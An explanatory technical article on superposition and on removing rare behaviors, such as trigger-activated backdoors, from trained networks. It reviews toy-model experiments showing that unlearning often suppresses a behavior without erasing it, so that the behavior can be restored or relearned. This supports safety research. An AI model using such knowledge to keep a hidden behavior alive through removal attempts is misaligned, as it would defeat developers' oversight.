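# Removing a rare behavior from a neural network when its features are entangled with common ones

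## Superposition, rare behaviors and what counts as removing one

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples. A loss function scores the network's errors, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points out that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

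A trained network may therefore behave in ways its developer never intended on a small share of inputs. A language model might write insecure code whenever a prompt contains one odd phrase, or an image classifier might mislabel any picture with a certain sticker in the corner. The developer wants to remove that behavior without changing anything else. Retraining from scratch is expensive and works only if the developer knows which data to leave out, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a behavior from a network that is already trained.

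How well a developer can remove a rare behavior depends on how the network stores it. If the behavior depended only on a few neurons that did nothing else, switching them off would be enough. But a network can also store a rare behavior in the same neurons, directions and weights that serve common ones, and removing it then means changing something the developer wanted to keep.

### Features, directions and superposition

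Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, one per neuron. The activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in that space. A feature present with strength *x* moves the point a distance *x* along its direction, and the movements from several features add up.

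Much of this vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The paper gives evidence that features are directions, but it offers three working definitions of a feature without committing to any. This complicates removal because it leaves unclear where the thing to be removed ends.

A space with *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. This causes interference, in which one feature's activity disturbs the reading of another that overlaps with it. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features.

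The standard demonstration uses a tiny autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the input to a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, and the network outputs ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*.

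Suppose a network is trained to represent five features in two hidden dimensions. If the features are active on most inputs, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If they are seldom active, it keeps all five, and when they are equally important and equally rare, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings along the other four should be zero, but they are cos 72°, about 0.31, for the two neighbors and cos 144°, about −0.81, for the two far corners. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset reduces the 0.31 readings. The offset also weakens the true signal, so the network compensates with longer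 directions. This works well when one feature is active at a time, but when two are active, their contributions mix and the readings become inaccurate.

### Why rarity leads to sharing

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses two features and one dimension to show why a network would make such errors. Each feature is independently on with probability *p*. The network places them in opposite directions on one axis, so a positive value means the first feature and a negative value means the second. The reading is exact unless both are on, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as absent. This happens with probability *p*², so the total expected error over the two features is 2*p*². If the network instead gives the axis to one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the expected error is *p*. Sharing is better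 whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is fifty times as large.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that superposition increases as features become rarer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses this relationship, varying sparsity to control how much 100 features overlap in 20 hidden units.

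The calculation makes all features equally rare, which makes it easier for them to share dimensions. A feature that is rarer than the others gets less room and can be lost entirely. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five feature directions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, and then changed the frequency of one. When they made it more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Past a certain point the pentagon collapsed. The four common features settled into two opposite pairs, and the rare one ended with a direction of length zero, which means the network no longer represented it. Features can also be lost when all of them are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of partial representation, in which a network represents more equally important features than it has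 dimensions but still leaves some out.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the same competition as the spending of a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The numerator measures the length of the feature's direction, and the denominator sums over its overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/2. Each corner of the pentagon has capacity 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, so the five corners together use up the two available dimensions. Total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions.

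When the loss is as low as the total capacity allows, giving a feature that shares dimensions slightly more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount whichever feature it is. A feature gets a whole dimension if the same increase would still lower the loss by more than that amount at capacity 1, and gets no capacity if it would lower the loss by less than that amount even at capacity 0.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one such model exactly, a network that computes weighted sums of squares. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis *k*, which is the average of their fourth power after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is nearly always zero and occasionally large. When *k* is 3 or less, every feature gets a full dimension or none. When *k* is above 3, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ, where λ is a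 threshold set by the features' competition for dimensions. A feature that is zero on 99 inputs out of 100, and takes one of two opposite values on the rest, has a kurtosis of 100. At that kurtosis, features share dimensions across an about fiftyfold range of importance.

Importance here means weight in the loss. In this model, a feature that is far more important than the rest gets its own dimension, however rarely it occurs. A rare behavior is therefore a likely candidate for sharing dimensions, but it won't necessarily share them.

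In toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together take perpendicular directions if there is room, while features that seldom or never occur together tend to overlap, most often by pointing in opposite directions. A misbehavior that appears only when some common feature is absent would therefore be likely to overlap with that feature.

It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to large networks, as *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges. Nobody has the true list of features in a real network, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features per neuron indirectly, using sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary). In networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, they found about as many features as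 neurons, which means little or no superposition, and they suspect the inputs were not sparse enough to produce it. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the estimate peaked in the early layers and then declined. Whether a given rare behavior is in superposition therefore has to be checked case by case.

### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Neurons can respond to unrelated features without superposition. The simplest alternative cause is a rotation. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and Shi and colleagues note that rotating them back restores the original code without loss.

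Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a network can represent several features with one neuron even when other neurons are unused. Before training, the weights are random, and two unrelated features may happen to be most strongly tied to the same neuron. Training then strengthens these initial ties. Regularization (a penalty that discourages large values) and noise in the neurons can both have this effect. If each of 256 features starts out most strongly tied to a random one of 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs of features are expected to share a neuron (256 × 255 / (2 × 1,024)), even though the layer has four times as many neurons as features.

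Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the usual measures do not distinguish a neuron that mixes concepts from one that responds to a single word form with several meanings.

The cause of the entanglement affects how a developer can remove a feature. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a developer can work with directions instead of neurons and remove one feature while leaving the other intact. If two features share a neuron by chance, the network has room to move one of them elsewhere through further training. Under true superposition, no choice of axes separates all the features, and the network has no free space to move them to.

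### Four kinds of entanglement

Entanglement means that the behavior to be removed shares neurons, directions or weights with behaviors to be kept. The term covers several situations, and removal fails differently in each.

Shared neurons are the mildest, for the reason just given: perpendicular directions can run through the same neurons.

A feature is harder to remove when its direction overlaps with others, but it may not overlap with every feature in the layer. Scherlis and colleagues show that in networks that use their full capacity, features form blocks and interfere only with others in the same block. The ReLU autoencoder forms small blocks, such as pairs, triangles and pentagons, while the quadratic model forms one large block. Removing a feature could therefore put one kept feature at risk or hundreds, depending on the network's design.

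When two successive layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between them have to overlap too, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence, but their simplest example is plain arithmetic. A network must multiply each of two features by two. It puts them on one axis in opposite directions, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. No portion of that weight belongs to one feature more than to the other. Feature directions can overlap without this problem. In the small autoencoder, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) observes, each column of *W* matters only when its own feature is active, so zeroing the columns of inactive features has little effect on the output. The columns separate this way because the input has one number per feature,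 whereas a layer deep inside a network receives activations that are already mixed.

Features can also be entangled because their content is related. A wider network would not help with this, because the overlap doesn't come from a shortage of room. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found that many respond both to instances of a thing and to discussion of it, such as code with security holes and abstract talk about security holes. Deleting such a feature to stop a model from writing insecure code would probably also impair its ability to explain or repair insecure code. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a single feature may serve more than one of them.

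In the extreme case, a network does not represent two related features separately. When two features always occur together and there is capacity for only one, the toy models of Elhage and colleagues store their sum and discard their difference. No later change to the activations can then remove one feature and leave the other.

The damage should also differ between these situations. Damage from overlapping directions would affect subjects with no visible connection to the target, while damage from related content would affect neighboring subjects.

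### Rare in use and rare in training

A rare behavior is one that a network shows on a small fraction of inputs, or one that it learned from a small fraction of its training data. In the toy models, the two coincide because training and testing draw on the same stream of inputs. In other networks, they often differ. For example, a backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Its maker may have used thousands of training examples, even though almost no user will ever type the trigger. A small batch of training data may also teach a habit that appears in half of the network's answers.

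The arguments about capacity concern how often a behavior occurs in training, since the loss counts only what is in the training data. A backdoor trained with many examples could have a whole dimension to itself even if it fires once in a million uses. So we can't infer from a behavior's rarity in use that it shares dimensions with others.

### Ablation, steering and unlearning

Ablation sets a neuron, a direction, a feature or a weight component to zero or to its average value. The average is often safer, because some neurons are never quite at zero, and later layers may rely on their usual level. Ablating a direction *d* of length 1 replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, which also removes the part of every overlapping feature that lies along *d*.

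Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the network's activations, or subtracts one, while the network runs. It doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the steering stops.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a behavior or knowledge from a model's weights. It generally needs a forget set, which contains examples of what to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep. A common method raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

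Experiments are needed to establish whether a network has a part whose removal would eliminate one behavior and leave all others unchanged, although all of these methods make it easy to imagine one.

### Three tests of a removal

The obvious way to check whether a behavior is gone is to run the network on inputs that used to produce it. If the behavior no longer appears, its machinery may have been removed (erasure) or may remain with its output hidden (suppression). Looking inside the network does not always show which happened. In the example of two features on one axis, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, although a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. A poor score from a linear probe, the most common inspection tool, is therefore weak evidence that a feature has gone.

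Collateral damage is loss of performance on anything other than the target. Experimenters usually report it as an average over ordinary data. Under superposition, this average can hide damage, because the features most likely to overlap with a rare behavior are other rare features. If a removal ruins a kept feature that is active on one input in a hundred, accuracy on a general test falls by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Finding such damage requires testing rare abilities separately.

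The last test is relearning, the return of the removed behavior under further training. The return alone means very little, because any network that can still be trained can learn the behavior afresh, even after a perfect removal. The treated network has to be compared with a never-learned control, a network trained without the behavior and then given the same further training. If the treated network regains the behavior in 50 steps and the control also needs 50, the removal left nothing behind that this test can detect, but if the control needs 5,000, the treated network kept some of what it had learned.

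The control has to match the treated network in design, size and the rest of its training. Otherwise a difference in learning speed may reflect general ability. A good match also accounts for related knowledge. A network that knows a lot about programming will learn to write insecure code quickly whether or not it has done so before, and a control with the same knowledge has the same advantage.

Even a clean difference in relearning speed does not show that part of the behavior itself survived. The treated network might relearn faster simply because the deletion left room for a new feature. If one corner of the pentagon is deleted and the other four stay in place, the gap between the deleted corner's neighbors is 144° wide, and a new feature in the middle would give a reading of 0.31 on each of them. A control that only ever had the four features would, if it behaves like the networks of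 Elhage and colleagues, have arranged them in two opposite pairs at right angles. Its gaps would be only 90° wide, and a new feature in the middle of one would give a reading of 0.71 on each neighbor. If the wider gap explains the faster relearning, continued training on the retain set alone should shrink the advantage, since the four remaining directions would drift apart and close the gap.

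## Two features sharing one axis in a small autoencoder

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tried to remove one feature from a network small enough to trace every feature's contribution exactly. The network is an autoencoder with 16 inputs, four hidden units and 16 outputs. Each input is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise takes a random value between 0.2 and 1. The hidden activations are *h* = *Ex* and the outputs are ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), with separate weights for encoding (*E*) and decoding (*U*).

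B is the feature to remove and A is a feature to keep. Samanta and colleagues gave both features' directions a length of 0.2 and set the cosine of the angle between them, ρ. At ρ = −1, A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to reproduce the inputs, using 100 networks at each of 15 values of ρ from 0 to −1.

The entanglement here is an overlap of directions. Each of the 16 features is present on 10% of inputs, so B is no rarer than the others. The experiment therefore tests how overlap affects removal, but not how removal works when the target is much rarer than its neighbors.

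### The geometry of removing an overlapping direction

Let *u* and *v* be the directions of A and B, scaled to length 1, so that *u* · *v* = ρ. A's direction then has a part along B and a part perpendicular to B:

*u* = ρ*v* + √(1 − ρ²) *s*

Here *s* is a unit vector perpendicular to *v*. Ablating B's direction deletes ρ*v* and leaves √(1 − ρ²) *s*, which has squared length 1 − ρ². A readout along A's original direction would now return 1 − ρ² times A's true strength, whether ρ is positive or negative.

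This ablation is an orthogonal projection, which moves every point straight onto the space perpendicular to *v*. An oblique projection moves points at a slant and can delete B while leaving A unchanged. Such a map *P* must satisfy *Pv* = 0 and *Pu* = *u*. Applying *P* to both sides of the equation above gives *u* = √(1 − ρ²) *Ps*, so *Ps* = *u*/√(1 − ρ²). Every linear map that meets both conditions therefore stretches *s* from length 1 to 1/√(1 − ρ²).

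| Size of ρ | Squared length of A after an orthogonal cut | Least amplification if a linear map spares A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

The amplification can also harm A by increasing interference from other features. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a third feature points along *s*. Before the edit, that feature adds 0.44 times its strength to the reading of A. After the oblique projection, it adds 2.29 times its strength, about five times as much.

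When ρ is 1 or −1, A and B lie on the same line, and any linear map that sends one to zero also sends the other to zero. Only a nonlinear operation, such as a ReLU, can then treat them differently.

### How much overlap arises by chance

A large language model has far more than four dimensions, so two unrelated directions in it are usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same scale for 384 dimensions, where it is 0.051. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of some Llama language models, it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

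At that width, removing one direction takes away on average 1/4,096, or 0.024%, of the squared length of a randomly placed feature. Among a million random features, even the one closest to the removed direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it and would lose about 0.6% of its squared length. Arranging the features more carefully could not lower the average much. Under a bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the root-mean-square cosine between features cannot fall below about 1/√*m* when they far outnumber the *m* dimensions.

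Real activations don't fill the space so evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a given layer of Llama adds to the model's running activations cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. When neighboring layers processed different pieces of text, the cosines between their vectors had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the chance value. Each vector probably combines many features, so this figure is only a rough guide to the overlap between single features. But at a cosine of 0.033, a kept feature would still lose only 0.1% of its squared length.

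So when features overlap only by chance, one small cut does little damage in a wide network. Large damage requires either many cuts or structured overlap, where training has placed directions close together or opposite each other for a reason. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a similar distinction between incidental interference and geometry that carries meaning. For example, a model may keep the days of the week in one small subspace to represent their order.

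### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which aims to make a concept undetectable by any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. For activations labeled by whether the concept is present, the paper proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, exactly when the two groups have the same average activation.

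Many linear maps make the group averages equal. To find the one with the smallest mean squared change, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the directions along which the group averages differ and undoes the rescaling. The result is generally an oblique projection, which removes at most one direction when the concept is either present or absent.

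Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP for removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations. INLP is an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction the classifier relies on. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the information partly readable, whereas LEACE removed 17. If the removed dimensions were random, a kept feature would lose on average 47% of its squared length to INLP and 2% to LEACE.

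Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models, and compared this with erasing random subspaces of the same size. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, random erasure left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte of text. The largest increase from random erasure, in a much smaller model, was from 0.90 to 0.99. This fits the estimate that chance overlap does little damage. Erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the Llama model's loss to 1.73. That rise combines any collateral damage with the effect of losing part of speech itself, which a model needs to predict the next word. SAL, a related method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations, raised the loss to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to damage to other features.

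Part of speech is very unlike a rare behavior, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts. Their guarantee also covers only linear classifiers and a particular kind of score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank inputs with the concept above inputs without it, even when the two groups have equal averages. The guarantee doesn't protect any particular feature the developer wants to keep.

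Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add that protection in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLICE, is an oblique projection that removes one concept and leaves the covariance between the activations and a second label unchanged. It requires that the two concepts not occupy the same directions, which corresponds to ρ not being 1 or −1.

Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from associating professions such as plumber with "he" by stereotype, while keeping factual associations such as that between "waitress" and "she". In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, one unit of factual evidence originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE preserved the covariance exactly, as designed, yet the model relied on the factual evidence more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the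 factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 after SPLICE and to 7.7 after LEACE. The researchers warn that their method can distort the activations and sometimes fails in middle layers. An oblique map can therefore protect a related concept better than LEACE, but preserving a statistical relationship doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior stays the same.

### Cutting the direction or silencing the output

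In the small autoencoder with ρ = −1, no linear map of the hidden layer can remove B and spare A. Samanta and colleagues compared several edits on 30 such networks. They used AUROC to measure how well B's output still detects B. AUROC is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without it, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

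| Edit | AUROC of B's output | A's mean squared error | Mean squared error of the 15 kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Cut B's direction from the hidden layer | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| Apply LEACE to the hidden layer | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to be small, encoder frozen | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

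Cutting the direction more than doubled A's error. Always treating A as absent would give an error of about 0.041, so after the cut A's output was worse than no output. The average error over the kept outputs rose by only a fifth, which understates the damage to A. The other 14 kept outputs also got worse, but that would not carry over to a wide network. In four dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically 0.5 in size, and a single cut removes a quarter of the space.

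The two edits to B's output did not change A's output, and could not have, because the encoder was frozen and B's output weights and bias do not affect A's output. The overlap causes damage only if the developer edits the hidden layer.

Samanta and colleagues trained B's output to be small by adding a penalty on its square to the reconstruction loss. The loss would be lowest with an output 1/17 as large as the best reconstruction, which would still rank inputs just as well. But training usually overshot and pushed the value entering B's ReLU below zero on almost every input, so the output was nearly always zero and its AUROC dropped to chance.

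The cut erased B's direct contribution to the hidden layer, but the trained edit only suppresses B, since the frozen encoder still adds it to the hidden activations at full strength. The output alone doesn't reveal this difference because both edits leave AUROC at about 0.5.

### Restoring one bias

When B alone is present with strength *m*, the value entering its ReLU is *qm* + *b*, where *q* measures how strongly B raises its own output and *b* is the output's bias. After suppression, *q* was still positive in all 100 networks with ρ = −1, so this value still rose with B, but the ReLU hid the increase by setting negative values to zero.

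Samanta and colleagues replaced *b* with the value they had saved after the original training and changed nothing else. Mean AUROC in these networks rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With an alarm threshold meant to flag 1% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B and falsely flagged 1.09% of those without it. For 1,000 inputs, about 100 of which contain B, that means roughly 36 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

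This recovery is partial, but the original detector was not very good either. In the 30 networks in the table, restoring the bias from just before suppression brought AUROC to 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression. Some of the remaining error comes from the shared axis. The hidden layer receives only the difference between B and A, so A alone at strength 0.3 produces the same activations as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, and no decoder can give the right answer for both inputs.

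A second patch shows why a recovery test needs inputs without the target. Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value of the suppressed score instead of restoring the bias. This increased B's output, which might look like recovery, but the patched output was larger for A alone than for B alone in all 100 networks, because A pushes the score further below zero than B does. On mixed inputs, the patched output had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing.

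Sharing an axis with A made almost no difference to how recoverable B was. When A and B were perpendicular, restoring the bias brought AUROC to 0.811, nearly the same as with ρ = −1. B was recoverable because the encoder had not changed and the output still had a usable score. Superposition may still have contributed, since even a B perpendicular to A shares four dimensions with 14 other features. The suppression experiment did not test this against a network with enough dimensions for all 16 features.

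How well the bias patch works also depends on the network's design. When Samanta and colleagues added a trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, restoring the bias brought AUROC to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In another version, they replaced the output's ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that does not set all negative values to zero. Suppression then shrank B's output from a typical size of 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the output could still detect B.

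The patch, which copies a number from an earlier version of the network, shows that much of the machinery for B survived suppression. It does not show how much sooner B would return under training, because nobody trained the suppressed networks on B again or compared them with a control that never learned B.

### When the other outputs weaken B

Training the encoder too changes the result. When Samanta and colleagues trained it at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501.

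To find the cause, they took the 30 networks with suppressed outputs, unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each for 5,000 steps. In the first copy, they trained only the 15 other outputs, with B still appearing in the inputs, and B's length fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. In the second, they did the same but always set B to zero in the inputs, and its length stayed at exactly 0.2. In the third, they trained only B's output, under the suppression loss, and its length fell to 0.1756. So most of the weakening came from training the outputs that the researchers wanted to keep, even though that training included no loss for suppressing B.

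The explanation is that B disturbs the other outputs without helping them. B occurs independently of the other features, so its presence carries no information about their values, and any part of B that reaches their outputs is noise. Samanta and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Let *v* now stand for B's full direction in the hidden layer, including its length. Let σ² be the variance of B's value and *n* the number of outputs. The loss on the kept outputs is then

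*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*

where the matrix *H* measures how strongly the kept outputs respond to each hidden direction. The added term is never negative. Gradient descent on this loss shrinks every part of *v* that affects the kept outputs and leaves any other part alone.

The theorem assumes that B is independent of the kept features and that the rest of the network stays fixed while *v* changes. With ReLU outputs, it also assumes that B never changes which outputs are active. The experiment did not meet the last two conditions, because the whole network trained at once. The theorem therefore gives a likely mechanism, and the comparison of the three copies is the evidence that something like it happens.

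The independence condition matters most for real behaviors. If B tends to occur with a kept feature, part of B's contribution can help predict that feature, and training may preserve that part. Entanglement through related content could protect a behavior from removal in this way.

The theorem also suggests that B's direction shrinks more slowly when B is rarer. When B appears in one input in ten, σ² is about 0.038. If B appeared in one input in a thousand, σ² would be about 0.0004, and under the theorem's conditions plain gradient descent would shrink B's direction about 90 times more slowly. Ordinary training on a retain set may therefore do little to remove a very rare behavior.

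This makes it harder to use retain-set training to check whether fast relearning comes only from a gap left among the feature directions. The extra training would close such a gap, but it could also weaken whatever remained of the behavior. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need a retain set that never contains the behavior's trigger, like the inputs with B set to zero.

B's direction was 80 times shorter than before, but it had not vanished. In the copies that trained only the other outputs when B was present, a linear probe of the hidden layer detected B with an AUROC of 0.508, close to guessing. A nonlinear probe built from decision trees reached 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Samanta and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Adding noise equal to 10% of the original size of the hidden activations lowered the tree probe's AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining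 trace of B was faint. The linear probe had missed this trace and given a nearly perfect score for erasure.

### How often opposed pairs form without being imposed

In most of these tests, Samanta and colleagues placed A and B on one axis themselves. To see whether training produces such pairs on its own, they trained 1,200 more autoencoders with free encoders. They varied the sparsity, the number of hidden units and how often A and B occurred together. When both were present, a gate removed one at random with a set probability. They counted a pair as opposed if its cosine was below −0.9.

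With no gate, 13 of 240 runs ended with A and B opposed. The count rose to 61 when the gate acted a quarter of the time and to 116 when it always acted. Samanta and colleagues caution that the gate also makes A and B individually rarer, so the rise cannot be attributed to reduced co-occurrence alone. This drop in frequency is small for sparse features. When the gate always acts, a feature present on 10% of inputs falls to 9.5%, while one present on 50% falls to 37.5%.

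Other experiments have also produced opposed pairs without imposing them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports two pairs in a trained toy model, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports them in autoencoders trained on word occurrences in real text. With few hidden units, those networks arranged the months of the year in a circle, and with more units they switched to opposed pairs of months that seldom occur together. But even with the full gate, fewer than half of the runs by Samanta and colleagues produced a pair, so features that never occur together do not always end up opposed.

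Letting the networks learn their own encoders also made recovery less reliable. In 30 such networks, which Samanta and colleagues did not select for any particular geometry, AUROC was 0.795 before suppression and 0.540 after suppression with the encoder frozen. Restoring the bias raised it to 0.658.

### What the result does not establish for language models

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning works the same way in language models. They did run a small test, with a 32-token vocabulary, on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. After they suppressed one token's output, raising its bias increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They point out that raising a token's bias always increases its probability, so the change is not evidence that the model had recovered the ability to use the token correctly. They had no matched tests on inputs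 where the token did not belong.

They also leave open whether the results hold for features that depend on one another, as most features of language do. A test on a language model would need a well-trained model, forget and retain sets, inputs with and without the target, measurements of collateral damage, and controls for restoration or relearning.

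## Erased logical clauses that return in a two-layer network

Samanta and colleagues did not test relearning. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, measured this in a network that answers yes or no to a logical formula, such as:

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ (x₁₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁₄ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₁₃ ∧ x₈)

The variables are inputs that are either true (1) or false (0), ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the correct answer is yes when every variable in at least one clause is true. The researchers used each clause as a simple stand-in for a concept and tried to make the network forget one clause, or sometimes two, while still recognizing the rest. Their formulas had four to eight clauses of four to eight variables each, so the target clause was no rarer than the others.

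### Reading a clause from the weights

The network has one hidden layer, which feeds a single output. Suppose a hidden neuron has a weight of 1 from each variable in the first clause and an offset of −3. It computes ReLU(x₆ + x₁₀ + x₁₁ + x₁₅ − 3), which is 1 when all four variables are true and 0 otherwise. If its weight into the output is positive, it pushes the answer toward yes, and Kodama and colleagues call it a positive neuron.

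Positive neurons often serve several clauses, which causes false alarms. If the same neuron also has weights of 1 from the second clause's variables, it outputs 1 when x₆, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₉ are true, although neither clause is complete. A negative neuron, which has a negative output weight, can correct this. For example, ReLU(x₆ + x₁₀ + x₁₁ − 3x₁₅) is 3 when only x₁₅ is missing from the first clause and 0 when the clause is complete. With an output weight of −1/3, it cancels the false alarm without weakening the response to the full clause.

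Trained networks use less tidy numbers and spread each clause over several neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on eight clauses of two variables each. The network encoded the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ on six positive neurons. One of the six also helped encode three other clauses, although no variable appeared in more than one clause. The network had enough neurons to give each clause its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent usually finds shared encodings because they far outnumber unshared ones.

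### Three ways to erase a clause

Kodama and colleagues compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to raise its loss on examples of the target clause.
- The task vector method first trains a copy of the network to recognize the target clause even better. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector, which the researchers then subtract from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original network's output probabilities on data without the target clause.

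They chose the settings for each method on formulas with four clauses of four variables. They considered only settings that brought the true positive rate on the target clause to zero, meaning the network no longer answered yes to any test input that satisfied only that clause. Of these, they picked the ones that best preserved the other clauses. They used the same settings for larger formulas, where the erasure may have been less complete. They do not report how well the other clauses survived.

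To see whether the clause was still encoded, they compared the weights from its variables before and after erasure. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) was at most 0.002 (about 4°) after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 (about 11°) after task vector subtraction. After distillation it was about 1 (a right angle), as expected for a network that started from different random weights. Cosine distance ignores length, so it would be zero even if erasure had halved all the clause's weights. But pictures of the full weight matrices also show little change after the first two methods, which suggests that these methods suppressed the clause and left most of its encoding in place.

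### How soon the clause returned

The researchers then trained the erased networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. They recorded when the true positive rate on the target reached 80%. The table gives the median number of epochs this took for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Erasure method | Trained on the target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
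|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs did not recover) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% did not recover) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

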